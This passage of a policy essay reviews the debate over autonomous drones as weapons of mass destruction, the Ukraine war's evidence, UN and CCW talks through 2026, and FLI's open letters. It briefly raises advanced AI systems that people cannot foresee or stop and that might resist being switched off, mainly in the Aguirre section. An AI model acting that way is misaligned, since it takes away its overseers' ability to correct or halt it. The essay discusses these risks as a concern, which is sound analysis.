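Scharre called it a "farce" to suggest that people would be helpless against small drones. The US government was working on ways to shoot down, jam and catch them, and he wrote that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. His opponents pointed to the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. They argued that the British had the strongest possible motive to find a defence, yet after nine months and 40,000 bomber sorties their countermeasures were at most 1.5% effective, less than at the start.

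The Blitz shows that a country under attack may fail to destroy the attacker's weapons in time. It is a poorer guide to how many people would die, because the British also built shelters, blacked out their cities and sent children to the countryside. These measures saved lives without bringing down any bombers, and Scharre's chicken wire is the same kind of measure. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher who also ran a company developing cheap autonomous drones, took a middle position in an article for Lawfare. He feared that slaughterbots were coming. He thought a defence was possible, but called it a hard research problem that governments should fund immediately.

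Scharre conceded that nobody could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, just as nobody can stop them from driving cars into crowds, but he did not accept that they would get military weapons in large numbers. Russell and his colleagues answered that mass-produced autonomous drones would probably cost less than an AK-47 rifle and would need no food, housing or training. They put the 2015 budget of the terrorist group ISIS at 2 billion dollars, enough for millions of drones "if they were available on the black market". The size of the budget does not address Scharre's objection, which was that governments could keep military weapons off the black market.

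Their argument about large coordinated attacks was stronger. At present only a state can attack with thousands of tanks or tens of thousands of soldiers, because only a state can organise so many people. Autonomous weapons would make most of that organisation unnecessary. The four concluded that an arms race would shift power from governments, which treaties and trade partly restrain, to groups that neither restrains.

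By the end of the article, the four claimed only that they and many other experts found it "plausible" that autonomous weapons can become scalable WMDs, not that this was an inescapable consequence. This weaker claim is easier to defend, and it may be enough to justify a treaty, since governments do not usually wait for certainty before acting against a weapon that might kill a million people.

In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) cited two recent attacks by non-state groups, one using 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria and the other using three remote-controlled boats against an oil tanker in the Red Sea. He predicted more and larger attacks, with more autonomy and eventually with swarms, but did not expect such groups to reach the scale of a WMD. He wrote that the two sides agreed on what engineers could build but disagreed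 about how people and institutions would react to it.

### Kyle Bogosian's objections

Scharre had said little about the physical limits of small drones. Kyle Bogosian, who had already written longer sceptical posts, discussed them in 2020 in an online discussion of Aguirre's essay *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*. He first said that, three years after the film, nobody seemed to be developing such drones in public, which he took as a sign that they were harder to make, or less useful, than campaigners claimed. Aguirre replied that the film was a speculative warning, like *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, and that a risk can be real before the event happens. He also pointed Bogosian to the Kargu, a Turkish armed drone.

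Bogosian thought an attack would cover only a small area. He wrote that a 100-dollar drone could fly about 100 metres, and that consumer drones with a range of several kilometres cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. A drone carrying a weapon and a computer would have less room for a battery. If he was right, Aguirre's price was too low for a weapon that could reach people across a city.

People would also have time to react. Bogosian guessed that small drones would need half an hour to spread ten kilometres, by which time the noise and social media would have alerted everyone. Most people are indoors or in vehicles at any moment, and the rest would have to hide only until the drones' batteries ran out. If such attacks became a familiar threat, cities could put light roofs over pavements and keep defensive drones ready.

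Aguirre called this analysis speculative and did not answer it figure by figure. He objected that Bogosian assumed defences would improve but weapons hardly would, and that governments would protect every place where people gather. He added that Bogosian had considered only drones, though there might be other autonomous weapons, and that even if all the defences worked, people would have to live with the expense and the fear. Bogosian answered that if the weapons improved, the defences would too, and asked which autonomous weapons Aguirre had in mind other than drones.

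Bogosian's figures were rough, and Aguirre was right that batteries and software would improve. But the objection about warning time applies to any drone. An attack that lasts half an hour gives people a chance to protect themselves, so multiplying the number of drones by a fixed success rate will probably give too high an estimate.

Bogosian and Aguirre came closest to agreeing on the question of industrial scale. Bogosian said that hundreds of thousands of killing machines would be a large industrial order that no terrorist group could manage, and that no army would build them for mass murder and then lose them. Aguirre agreed that for attacks with more than a thousand deaths, the greater danger was a smaller state that made or bought the weapons. He added that companies sell weapons abroad, as Chinese and Turkish firms already did with drones, and that states sometimes pass weapons to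 armed groups, as Syria did to Hezbollah. Aguirre thereby gave up much of the film's most frightening storyline, at least in its director's version, but the WMD claim does not depend on terrorists having the weapons.

Bogosian also doubted that precise weapons make countries more willing to fight, arguing that governments go to war mainly for their national interest. Aguirre thought autonomous weapons would tempt governments because they could attack without risking their own soldiers and because victims might not know who had sent the weapons. He said these were his main reasons for expecting wider conflict, rather than the weapons' precision.

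### What has happened since

Scharre and Bogosian were arguing about weapons that hardly existed. Since then, Russia and Ukraine have fought a war with enormous numbers of small drones. Its lessons are hard to interpret, partly because, as *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes, there is still no accepted test of whether a weapon is fully autonomous, and most specialists treat autonomy as a matter of degree. In Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024), T.X. Hammes of the US National Defense University says that full autonomy cannot exist, because a person always designs the weapon and sets its limits. By that standard, even the drones in *Slaughterbots* would not be fully autonomous. For the WMD claim, it is more useful to ask how many people an attack required and how many it killed.

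The 2015 argument depends on weapons that are both cheap and autonomous. Some weapons already choose their own targets. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) gives the example of long-range anti-ship missiles that can pick out a particular vessel from a group. These missiles are not WMDs in Aguirre's sense, since they are expensive and attack ships. Felix Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, writes that drones costing about 500 dollars have changed the war in Ukraine, and attributes 80% of its casualties to drone strikes. But people fly most of the small drones, at most leaving the last part of the attack to software.

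The software takes over mainly because of jamming. Each side tries to block the radio signals between the other's pilots and their drones, so Ukrainian firms sell equipment that keeps a drone on its target after it loses contact. *Stop Saying "AI"* treats this "last mile" autonomy as a fallback and does not count such drones as fully autonomous weapons. A drone chooses its own target if its software picks one after the pilot loses contact, but not if the pilot had already picked out a particular tank. Someone watching from outside may not be able to tell which happened.

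*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a Ukrainian commander who said in 2023 that his side already carried out "fully robotic operations without human intervention". It is unclear from the quotation what the machines decided for themselves. The same work calls the drone attack on retreating fighters in Libya, which Russell also cites, one of the first documented cases of weapons choosing targets without direct human control. It dates the attack to 2021, the year of the UN report, while Russell dates it to 2020. Neither gives a death toll. Even if the drones did act on their own, the attack is not evidence that such weapons can cause mass destruction.

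In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian forces were using teams of drones that AI helped to coordinate. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a researcher at RUSI, a British defence institute, who said these operations fell short of what many people would call a full swarm, in which hundreds of drones move together autonomously. Other analysts considered even this limited coordination a significant milestone. Scharre told 80,000 Hours in a later interview that tens of thousands of drones were on the front lines, but that people controlled most of them remotely and the drones were not really cooperating. He expected true swarms over the next several decades.

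Zachary Kallenborn proposed in an article for the Modern War Institute that governments should class armed, fully autonomous swarms as WMDs. He thought many armed drones could clearly cause mass casualties, though the number would depend heavily on the defences. Companies had been flying large numbers of drones together for years, and he noted that Intel flew 100 at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. But the drones in a display follow a planned routine and do not have to find targets.

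The war has weakened the case for Scharre's doubts about mass production and terrorists. Several countries now make small armed drones in huge numbers, and the United States began a programme called Replicator to field thousands of autonomous ones. Armies buy such drones to fight other armies, as Russell and his colleagues had expected. *Drones* (2024), a blog post about the film, says that the war had not yet produced slaughterbots but had made precise attacks 10 to 100 times cheaper, so that armed groups and even individuals could afford them. They would not need to steal military drones if ordinary ones were good enough. So far, though, Scharre has been right about the size of terrorist attacks.

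The evidence on defence gives both sides some support. Choussat reports that 75% of some types of drone never reach their targets, and Ukrainians have hung nets over miles of road, a defence similar to the chicken wire Scharre suggested. But the most important defence has been jamming, which cuts a drone off from its pilot or its navigation signals. A drone that needs neither would be much harder to stop, so the failure rate in this war may not hold in future ones.

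Still, the figures allow a rough check of Aguirre's estimate. If a drone costs 500 dollars, delivery doubles the price, as he assumed, and the success rate is 25%, each death would cost 4,000 dollars, ten times as much as he supposed. Killing 100,000 people would cost 400 million dollars. This total leaves out the pilots and assumes, too generously, that every drone that arrives kills someone. Many states could afford it anyway, so the price was probably never the strongest objection to the claim.

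No known attack in Libya or Ukraine meets Aguirre's definition. Drones have killed a great many people in Ukraine, but they relied on large numbers of pilots and technicians, and more attacks required more people. The premise about supervision, which Russell and his colleagues had treated as a matter of logic, has therefore not been fulfilled. *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, a scholarly volume, goes further and calls fully autonomous weapons largely a conceptual possibility. However, it uses the term for weapons completely beyond human control, and a slaughterbot could kill without being that independent.

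In July 2026 Choussat still described a mass attack by autonomous drones as a future event. He defends the WMD claim, but on different grounds from Russell, who had stressed how well a swarm could choose its victims. Choussat points out that armies keep human pilots because machines still have trouble telling friends from enemies on a battlefield, which doesn't matter to an attacker who does not care whom he kills. He thinks that ethics and armies' other needs limit such weapons more than engineering does, and that the states most likely to want them are weaker ones trying to deter a superpower. He considers it less important whether the weapons arrive in 5, 10 or 15 years than whether governments prepare for them.

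## Anthony Aguirre's 2020 case for treating autonomous weapons as an existential risk issue

The essay that contains Aguirre's WMD definition and cost example is aimed at effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Many of them prioritize existential risks, dangers that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future, and count AGI among the worst. Aguirre and his colleagues at FLI had a strong impression that some effective altruists thought autonomous weapons were a minor issue, although he had never seen anyone argue this in detail or in writing.

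In 2017, after Elon Musk and more than 100 other experts asked the UN to ban autonomous weapons, Kyle Bogosian told his fellow effective altruists to stay out of the campaign. He had served in a field artillery unit, and he thought philosophers had an unrealistic idea of how soldiers kill. In his account, an observer asks for fire, a fire direction centre checks the coordinates and a gun crew shoots, without anyone considering whether the killing is moral. If innocent people die, the blame often falls on a commander who set bad procedures, and Bogosian saw no reason why an engineer could not be blamed in the same way. He also disclosed that he had begun work on a research proposal for the US Army. Aguirre read Bogosian's posts only after writing his own essay, and the two then argued in the comments.

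Aguirre connected autonomous weapons with existential risk mainly through two arguments. Controlling the weapons could give governments practice for controlling AGI, and the weapons could make a nuclear war more likely. He thought drones could kill on the scale of a nuclear weapon, but he did not claim that they could wipe out humanity. He was most concerned about weapons that hunt people. He worried less about those that attack crewed vehicles and military bases, and he did not want to ban automatic defences against missiles.

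### A dry run for governing AGI

Rival governments may one day have to agree on limits to AGI and rely on each other to keep them. Aguirre argued that the necessary methods and institutions would not develop quickly or from nothing, so governments should begin with autonomous weapons. He called this both a dry run and a precedent. These are separate claims, since failed negotiations can still teach diplomats something without setting a precedent.

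Aguirre listed several similarities between autonomous weapons and AGI. Both invite a race in which a country or company neglects safety for fear of coming second. Governments and armed forces are certain to be involved in developing the weapons, and he thought that governments would probably be involved in developing AGI and that armed forces might be. He pointed out that bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that works on AI policy, deliberately leave out military questions because agreement is easier without them. Diplomats there therefore get no practice with the disputes over national power that would matter most in a race for AGI. Secrecy is also likely in both fields, which makes it harder to know whether a rival is keeping a promise.

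In both cases it is unclear who is responsible when a machine does something terrible. Aguirre extended this problem by asking what a weapon should do if its commander gives an illegal order. If the weapon can refuse, the army has a machine that may disobey its owner, which is much of what people fear from AGI. If it can't, the old objection that robots never refuse to shoot still applies.

Aguirre's most technical parallel concerns unpredictability. An army wants to know how its weapons will behave, but a battle can easily produce situations unlike anything in their training data. When autonomous weapons fight each other, the enemy can exploit a weapon that follows simple rules, so each army has a reason to make its weapons more flexible and harder to predict, even for itself. Aguirre expected better AI to make weapons even less predictable, and he compared this to the general problem of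 AI systems whose actions people can neither foresee nor stop in time. One commenter doubted that the comparison was useful. The commenter wrote that programmers defend a computer system by understanding it thoroughly and allowing randomness only in a few well-understood places, and that anyone who has to fight an AGI has probably lost already.

Aguirre also observed that, as both technologies improve, the danger shifts from their incompetence to their competence. A crude weapon may shoot a child with a toy gun, while an accurate one can carry out a massacre. A weak AI system may botch its task, while a very capable one may succeed at something people never wanted.

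The parallels between autonomous weapons and AGI are more convincing when they concern governments than when they concern control. States would have to negotiate and enforce an AGI agreement much as they would a weapons treaty. A swarm that reacts unexpectedly to another swarm is dangerous, but it does not plan to stop people from switching it off, so engineers could make swarms perfectly predictable and still not know how to control an AGI.

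### Why he called weapons the easiest win

Aguirre thought that if military powers could agree on anything about AI, it would be limiting autonomous weapons. Leading AI researchers polled on a set of proposed principles gave their highest rating to avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. In a European survey, 73% of people supported a treaty against the weapons, although the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had commissioned the survey, and Aguirre acknowledged that the public probably understood little about the subject. Few if any companies were making money from the kinds of weapon that a treaty might ban, and arms manufacturers could earn plenty from defences against them.

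Aguirre proposed starting with a ban on slaughterbots, which are easy to abuse and give a major power little military advantage. That makes a ban easier to get but also weakens it as a precedent, because a country that gives up a weapon it hardly wants might still refuse to give up AGI, which it might want very badly.

### The escalation argument and its arithmetic

Aguirre's other argument concerns the risk of nuclear war. He estimated that a nuclear war would probably kill between one and seven billion people in its first year, and cited estimates that put the chance of one between great powers over the next few decades at between 0.5% and 20%. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth, so that 0.5% became 0.55% or 20% became 22%, the expected number of additional deaths would be between 500,000 and about 150 million.

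Aguirre thought autonomous weapons would raise the risk of war, partly because governments would be tempted to fight more often if they could attack without risking soldiers. He worried most that two sides' weapons might react to each other faster than people could step in. Human officers can hesitate in a crisis, but an army whose weapons wait for a human decision may lose to one whose weapons don't. Even Paul Scharre, who criticized *Slaughterbots*, had concluded in his dissertation that widespread use of fully autonomous weapons would probably undermine stability because of the risk of unintended attacks.

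Against this, robots might save the lives of the soldiers they replace. To compare the two effects, Aguirre imagined a war in which N soldiers would die. Pn is the probability that this war, fought by people, leads to a nuclear war that kills M people. Py is the same probability if machines do the fighting. The expected deaths are:

- with human soldiers, N + Pn × M
- with machines, Py × M

Subtracting the total for human soldiers from the total for machines gives the extra deaths from automation, (Py − Pn)M − N. Aguirre instead wrote (Py − Pn)(M − N), which does not follow from his own terms. His version multiplies the soldiers' lives by a tiny probability, so they barely affect the result, and any increase in the risk of nuclear war, however small, counts against automation. In the correct version, automation increases total deaths only if it raises the probability of nuclear war by more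 than N/M.

That threshold is still very low. If automation spares 50,000 soldiers and a nuclear war would kill one billion people, N/M is 0.00005, so raising the risk of nuclear war by 0.005 percentage points would cancel out the lives saved. With an increase of only 0.001 percentage points, automation would save 40,000 lives on balance, but Aguirre's formula would show a loss of about 10,000. The mistake therefore matters only when the increase in risk is extremely small.

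It is much harder to know whether autonomous weapons would increase the risk of nuclear war at all. Nobody can measure a change of 0.005 percentage points in that risk, and if automation reduced it by that much, the same formula would give a strong argument for automation. Bogosian thought a reduction was possible because a country can accept money for a destroyed machine but not for dead soldiers, which might make a clash between robots easier to settle. He also found it inconsistent to claim that the weapons would seem free of risk to the governments using them and that they would cause dangerous escalation. But both can be true, since a raid may look safe to the leader who orders it and still start a war.

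He also doubted that robots would increase deaths in ordinary wars. In a paper he wrote as an undergraduate and cited in 2017, he assumed that half of a war's casualties are civilians and found that robots would raise total casualties only if governments considered the difference between losing an army of people and losing comparable machines to be more than a third of the total cost of war. He added that remotely piloted vehicles spare soldiers too, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not remove any temptation to fight. Aguirre concedes much of this in a footnote, where he says the United States could attack with piloted microdrones in most circumstances even under a ban.

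In 2020 Bogosian estimated that automation would save some 650,000 lives over three decades if it prevented a quarter of the deaths in conflicts involving states, which were then about 87,000 a year. That is slightly more than the low end of Aguirre's range for nuclear deaths but a tiny fraction of the high end. Bogosian offered four billion deaths and a 10% chance as middle values for nuclear war. With those values, automation would cause more deaths than it prevented if it raised the chance of nuclear war by more than about one six-hundredth of its present level. He still thought an increase of a tenth was too pessimistic, but he came to agree that the risk of nuclear escalation mattered much more than some of the direct effects.

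### Objections to the dry run

Bogosian agreed that military AI could be good practice but drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote in 2017 that no machine would face stricter demands for safety and ethics than one built to kill, so people worried about AI should help armies test such machines and apply the lessons elsewhere. A ban would lose that opportunity. He later added that the aim should be to prepare for developing AGI safely, not for banning it.

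Aguirre replied that a ban on all autonomous weapons was very unlikely and not really what anyone wanted. He said engineers could still practise on non-lethal weapons and on defences, and society could decide in other settings, such as the courts, which grave decisions to leave to machines. This is a fairly good answer to the worry about engineering practice. The disagreement about AGI is harder to settle, because FLI has since called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and practice in prohibiting things is useful to anyone who wants such a prohibition.

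Bogosian also suggested that governments would agree more easily on civilian AI, supercomputers or internet connections than on weapons. Aguirre answered that few people cared enough about these to push for a treaty, and that an agreement would mean more in a field that matters to armed forces. Later votes offer him some support. In November 2026 a UN committee approved a draft on non-military AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). A month earlier, 163 states had backed a resolution on autonomous weapons. The comparison is rough, because the AI draft was about the UN's role in discussing the technology, and countries that dislike that role may still agree on rules elsewhere.

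Bogosian had a better case on whether a weapons treaty was achievable. He wrote that arms control seemed to work only while the weapons were not vital to national security, and that agreement on AI weapons would become harder as they became more useful in battle. Defence companies might also start lobbying for them. He asked whether anyone had learned much about AGI from the landmine treaty. Aguirre preferred the example of the Biological Weapons Convention, from which he thought governments had learned something about managing a dangerous technology together.

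Another reader feared that a treaty could only delay autonomous weapons, not prevent them, since Amazon, university researchers and makers of farm drones were developing the same navigation software as the armed forces. Aguirre accepted that nobody could keep such weapons from determined people forever, but he thought amateurs would never build a drone weapon of mass destruction, whereas major powers might in an open arms race.

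A commenter named Ben questioned the link between autonomous weapons and AGI. He saw a more than 30% chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come from people trying to do science and engineering or to sell profitable services, and he did not see how a treaty about warfare would help in that case. Aguirre conceded that the work on weapons would then be less relevant and that bodies such as the OECD would matter more. Private companies have led AI development since then, so his concession is more significant than it may have seemed at the time.

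Ben and another commenter, Oliver, also thought FLI had not made the case for legislation. Ben wanted to see a workable proposal before any campaign. He doubted that requiring a human in the loop would change much, because someone could press "confirm" every time without understanding what the machine was doing. Oliver believed that most regulation does more harm than good. He complained that FLI assumed a good law on autonomous weapons existed and promoted the idea with viral videos instead of careful analysis.

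Aguirre answered that armed forces will have some policy on these weapons whatever campaigners do, and that some policies, such as giving up autonomous WMDs, make much less sense for a country to adopt without an international agreement. He thought the right comparison was with arms control treaties, not business regulation. His essay outlined a proposal to ban a few clearly defined classes of weapon and negotiate rules on the sale, tracking and human control of the rest. It did not explain how an inspector would tell a legal drone from an illegal one if they differed only in software.

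Aguirre expected each agreement to make the next one easier. Oliver countered that if researchers worried about AI campaign for a bad rule on weapons, people will trust them less when they ask for rules on AGI. A treaty that worked might well make later agreements easier, while a useless or harmful one could have the effect Oliver feared.

### The UN votes and the Geneva talks

The UN had never passed a resolution on autonomous weapons when Aguirre wrote his essay. The General Assembly adopted the first in 2023, as Stop Killer Robots recorded. Podar (2024), in *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, reports 152 votes in favour that year and 166 the next. Russia opposed the resolution from the start, and its delegate explained in the 2023 debate why it would vote against it, according to the United Nations record.

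In 2024 Belarus and North Korea joined Russia in voting no, and 15 countries abstained, including China, India, Iran, Israel and Ukraine. Many of these countries were investing heavily in military AI, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). The resolution also set up talks in New York open to every country, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*.

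The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes before the full Assembly. It backed the resolution by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, in 2024, and by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, in 2025. In October 2026, 163 states voted in favour. Support has been very broad but has not grown much. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* quotes the 2025 text's warnings about an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict. Aguirre's worries about escalation had become ordinary diplomatic language, but in the resolution states asked only that the CCW finish its preparatory work "with a view to future negotiations".

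That work had been moving slowly. In 2023 the CCW's members told their expert group to draft the elements of an agreement by consensus, without deciding whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and kept revising a draft. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to begin negotiations, and a year later more than 70 countries supported using it to do so, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons on 5 September 2026. They still had not decided whether an agreement would be legally binding.

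They were due to decide what to do next at the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of that year. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The conference also had to cancel some formal meetings because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

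The compromise gave the expert group two years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The group must again work by consensus.

Opposition extended beyond Russia and the United States. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian article based on The Guardian's reporting, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. China, Iran and Ukraine, which had all abstained in 2024, supported a new protocol or were open to one. A vote for the Assembly's resolution was therefore a poor guide to what a government would accept in a treaty.

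### What the talks mean for the precedent claim

Six years after Aguirre's essay, there is no treaty to serve as the precedent he hoped for. If weapons were the easiest case, an international agreement on AGI now looks less likely. But Aguirre may have overestimated how easy it would be to agree on weapons. Small drones have become central to the war in Ukraine since he wrote, and Bogosian had predicted that agreement would become harder as AI weapons became more useful. Governments might also treat AGI differently. A country can expect to control its own drones, but if its leaders came to believe that nobody could control a superintelligence, they would have a selfish reason not to build one.

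Aguirre's claim about a dry run has held up better, because diplomats have learned from the talks how slow negotiating under a consensus rule can be. It took 12 years to get from the first Geneva meeting to an agreed definition, and the CCW has passed no new weapons law in 30 years, according to Antena 3. Anyone planning an agreement on AGI could choose a forum without a veto from the start, and Reuters reported that some observers and former military officers want states to consider doing so for weapons. That lesson may come too late if AGI arrives sooner than a treaty negotiated in this way could.

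A non-binding agreement in 2028 would still be useful. It could define autonomous weapons and specify which decisions people must make themselves, and later negotiators could build on it. But it would not show that rival powers will give up a technology they want, or let others check that they have, and an agreement on AGI would probably require both. A binding treaty without the United States and Russia would have clearer rules but leave the same doubt about whether the leading military powers can restrain themselves.

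Agreement between the United States and China might be a more useful precedent for AGI than either of these. American delegates said at the review conference that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons that week, but the United States was still reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

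## Max Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute's open letters, 2015 to 2026

Max Tegmark approached autonomous weapons as one of several dangers to humanity. In 2014 he founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) with Meia Chita-Tegmark, Victoria Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. They wanted to keep powerful new technologies from causing a catastrophe on the largest scale. Tegmark, Russell and Stephen Hawking also advised Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), according to the centre's *Complacency in the face of AI risk*. Besides its letters on AI, FLI has organised appeals supporting a UN ban on nuclear weapons and opposing nuclear escalation in Ukraine.

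### The two letters of 2015

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its first open letter, on AI in general, in January 2015 after a conference in Puerto Rico. The signatories wrote that AI could bring huge benefits, and they asked for research on how to obtain them while avoiding the pitfalls. FLI lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among them, along with Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Australia. Hinton and Bengio signed this letter more than two years before the Canadian letter on weapons. Their signatures do not show that they already feared human extinction, since a researcher without that fear could also ask for more research.

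The weapons letter came six months later. Tegmark (2015) reported in *Open letter on AI weapons* that Russell and Walsh had announced it at a press conference in Buenos Aires during the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's main gatherings. FLI had helped to organise it. The signatories included 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics associations.

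The 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons set most of the usual arguments aside. It mentioned that robots could spare a country's own soldiers but might also make it readier to fight, and did not try to settle the matter. Its main question was whether to start an arms race in AI weapons. It warned that a race was virtually inevitable if any major military power pressed ahead. Because the weapons need no rare materials, it argued, every significant power could mass-produce them, and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Sooner or later they would reach the black market, and then terrorists, dictators and warlords could use them for assassinations or to kill a particular ethnic group. The comparison with a cheap rifle explains how the weapons might spread but leaves out the scalability that Russell had stressed in Geneva three months earlier.

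The signatories asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, which would still allow defensive ones. They wrote nothing about superintelligence or loss of control, although the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was working on both. FLI's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) has an item on the weapons letter directly below one on AI safety grants. FLI had just chosen 37 research teams to share 7 million dollars, mostly from Elon Musk and partly from the Open Philanthropy Project. The same issue mentions Russell speaking about the weapons in Buenos Aires and about the risks of AI at a think tank in Washington.

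### The Asilomar principles and the 2018 pledge

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought AI researchers together at Asilomar in California, where they agreed on a list of principles that FLI calls one of the earliest and most influential of its kind. The principles include avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons and developing superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Both causes fitted easily on one list because nobody had to rank them or assign tasks and deadlines.

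The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (July 2018) committed its signatories to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of the weapons, whereas the earlier weapons letter had only asked for a ban. The signatories still wanted governments to pass laws, and gave the lack of such laws as their reason for making the pledge.

A government can ignore a petition without affecting its weapons programme, but if enough engineers refuse to work on the programme, the government has to find others or do without. The pledge also gives outsiders a commitment to hold a company to. But it has no inspectors or penalties, and the people most willing to build the weapons had no reason to sign. The word "support" is also vague, so a company that sells general-purpose vision software to an army could argue that it supports no particular weapon.

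Tegmark announced the pledge at that year's IJCAI in Stockholm. *About the LAWS Pledge* (Conn, 2018) lists Google DeepMind, University College London and the robotics company Clearpath among the signatories. The European and Swedish AI associations, which helped organise the conference, also signed. Ariel Conn, who handled the announcement for FLI, explained that the pledge did not cover drones under human control or systems that only shoot down other weapons.

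Tegmark said that AI weapons were as "disgusting and destabilizing as bioweapons" and that governments should deal with them in the same way. The pledge's signatories, however, had agreed that autonomous weapons differ considerably from nuclear, chemical and biological ones, because a single group could too easily start an arms race that the world lacks the tools to manage. Tegmark was probably thinking of the stigma that biological weapons carry. The pledge is more concerned with enforcement, where the comparison with biological weapons is less encouraging.

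### The weapons letter and the pause letter compared

The Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, nearly eight years after its weapons letter. The 2023 letter does not contain the word "weapon".

In 2015 the signatories feared that terrorists and dictators would obtain machines that obeyed them. In 2023 the signatories asked whether to let machines flood the media with propaganda, take over all the jobs, and perhaps outnumber and replace humanity, and whether to risk "loss of control of our civilization". Some of these dangers involve misuse, but the last ones concern what AI systems might do regardless of what their owners want. Both groups also feared a race. The 2015 signatories hoped to prevent one between armed forces, while those in 2023 thought AI companies were already in one and that it was out of control.

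The weapons letter called for a ban on one use of AI without restricting research, while the pause letter called for a halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. During the pause, companies and outside experts were to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would enforce. The pause letter also called for new regulators, legal liability for harm, a way to track large concentrations of computing power, and public money for safety research.

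The weapons letter has no addressee, though only governments could do what its signatories wanted. The pause letter's signatories addressed "all AI labs" and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly. This looked easier because only a few companies could train such systems, so nobody needed the consent of more than a hundred countries. But each company would have had to trust its competitors to stop too.

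The campaigners of 2015 also set no deadline. They said only that the weapons were feasible within years, not decades. The signatories of 2023 wanted a six-month pause to begin immediately. No country could have set up the regulators and auditors in that time, though a pause that short sounded reasonable. The signatories did not say what should happen if nothing was ready when the pause ended.

The 2015 letter cited the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons, nuclear weapons in space and blinding lasers as precedents. The pause letter's examples of technologies that society has halted are human cloning, heritable changes to human DNA, eugenics, and gain-of-function research, which gives a virus or other organism new abilities and sometimes makes it more dangerous. These suit a request to stop research better than arms treaties would. Eugenics is an odd choice because it was a policy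 that became discredited, not a technology that anyone paused. The others are better examples, though few companies expected large profits from human cloning. FLI's own campaign against autonomous weapons would have been a poor precedent because it had still not produced a treaty.

The pause letter's signatories drew on FLI's earlier work by quoting the Asilomar principle about planning for advanced AI with care equal to the change it could bring. They did not quote the principle about weapons.

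### Why people signed the pause letter

In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 emails to the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and to nearly all the early signatories connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories; the others could fill in a form. They wrote the study for a university course, without peer review, and let interviewees approve how it presented them.

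Almost none of them had signed in the hope of a six-month pause, most did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears, and one had not read the whole letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the letter's request and its reasons were wrong.

They signed because they wanted AI development to slow down and hoped to get the attention of the public and regulators. Some also thought the letter would give cautious companies an excuse to hold back. Vardi valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market. James Koppel, who did fear extinction, said he would do a lot to convince even one person to take the risks more seriously.

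Their own worries ranged from false information and lost jobs to the power of a few large companies. Many disliked that the industry released systems nobody fully understood. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, called this "bad engineering" and asked people to imagine a railway run on the motto "move fast and break things".

Some signatories raised the subject of weapons even though the letter had left it out. Phillip Isola, who studies computer vision at MIT, was most worried about countries adapting the new models for war, which he thought would create an arms race. For him, at least, the military danger that FLI had warned of in 2015 was still a reason to sign in 2023. Isola, Vardi and one anonymous signatory also mentioned regulating advanced AI as strictly as nuclear and biological weapons.

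The sample was 37 volunteers, with one university overrepresented, so it cannot show what tens of thousands of signatories thought. It still shows that a signature is poor evidence that the signer believed AI threatens human extinction, even among the experts FLI had approached personally before publication. People may have signed the weapons letter for equally mixed reasons.

### The statement of 2025 and the declaration of 2026

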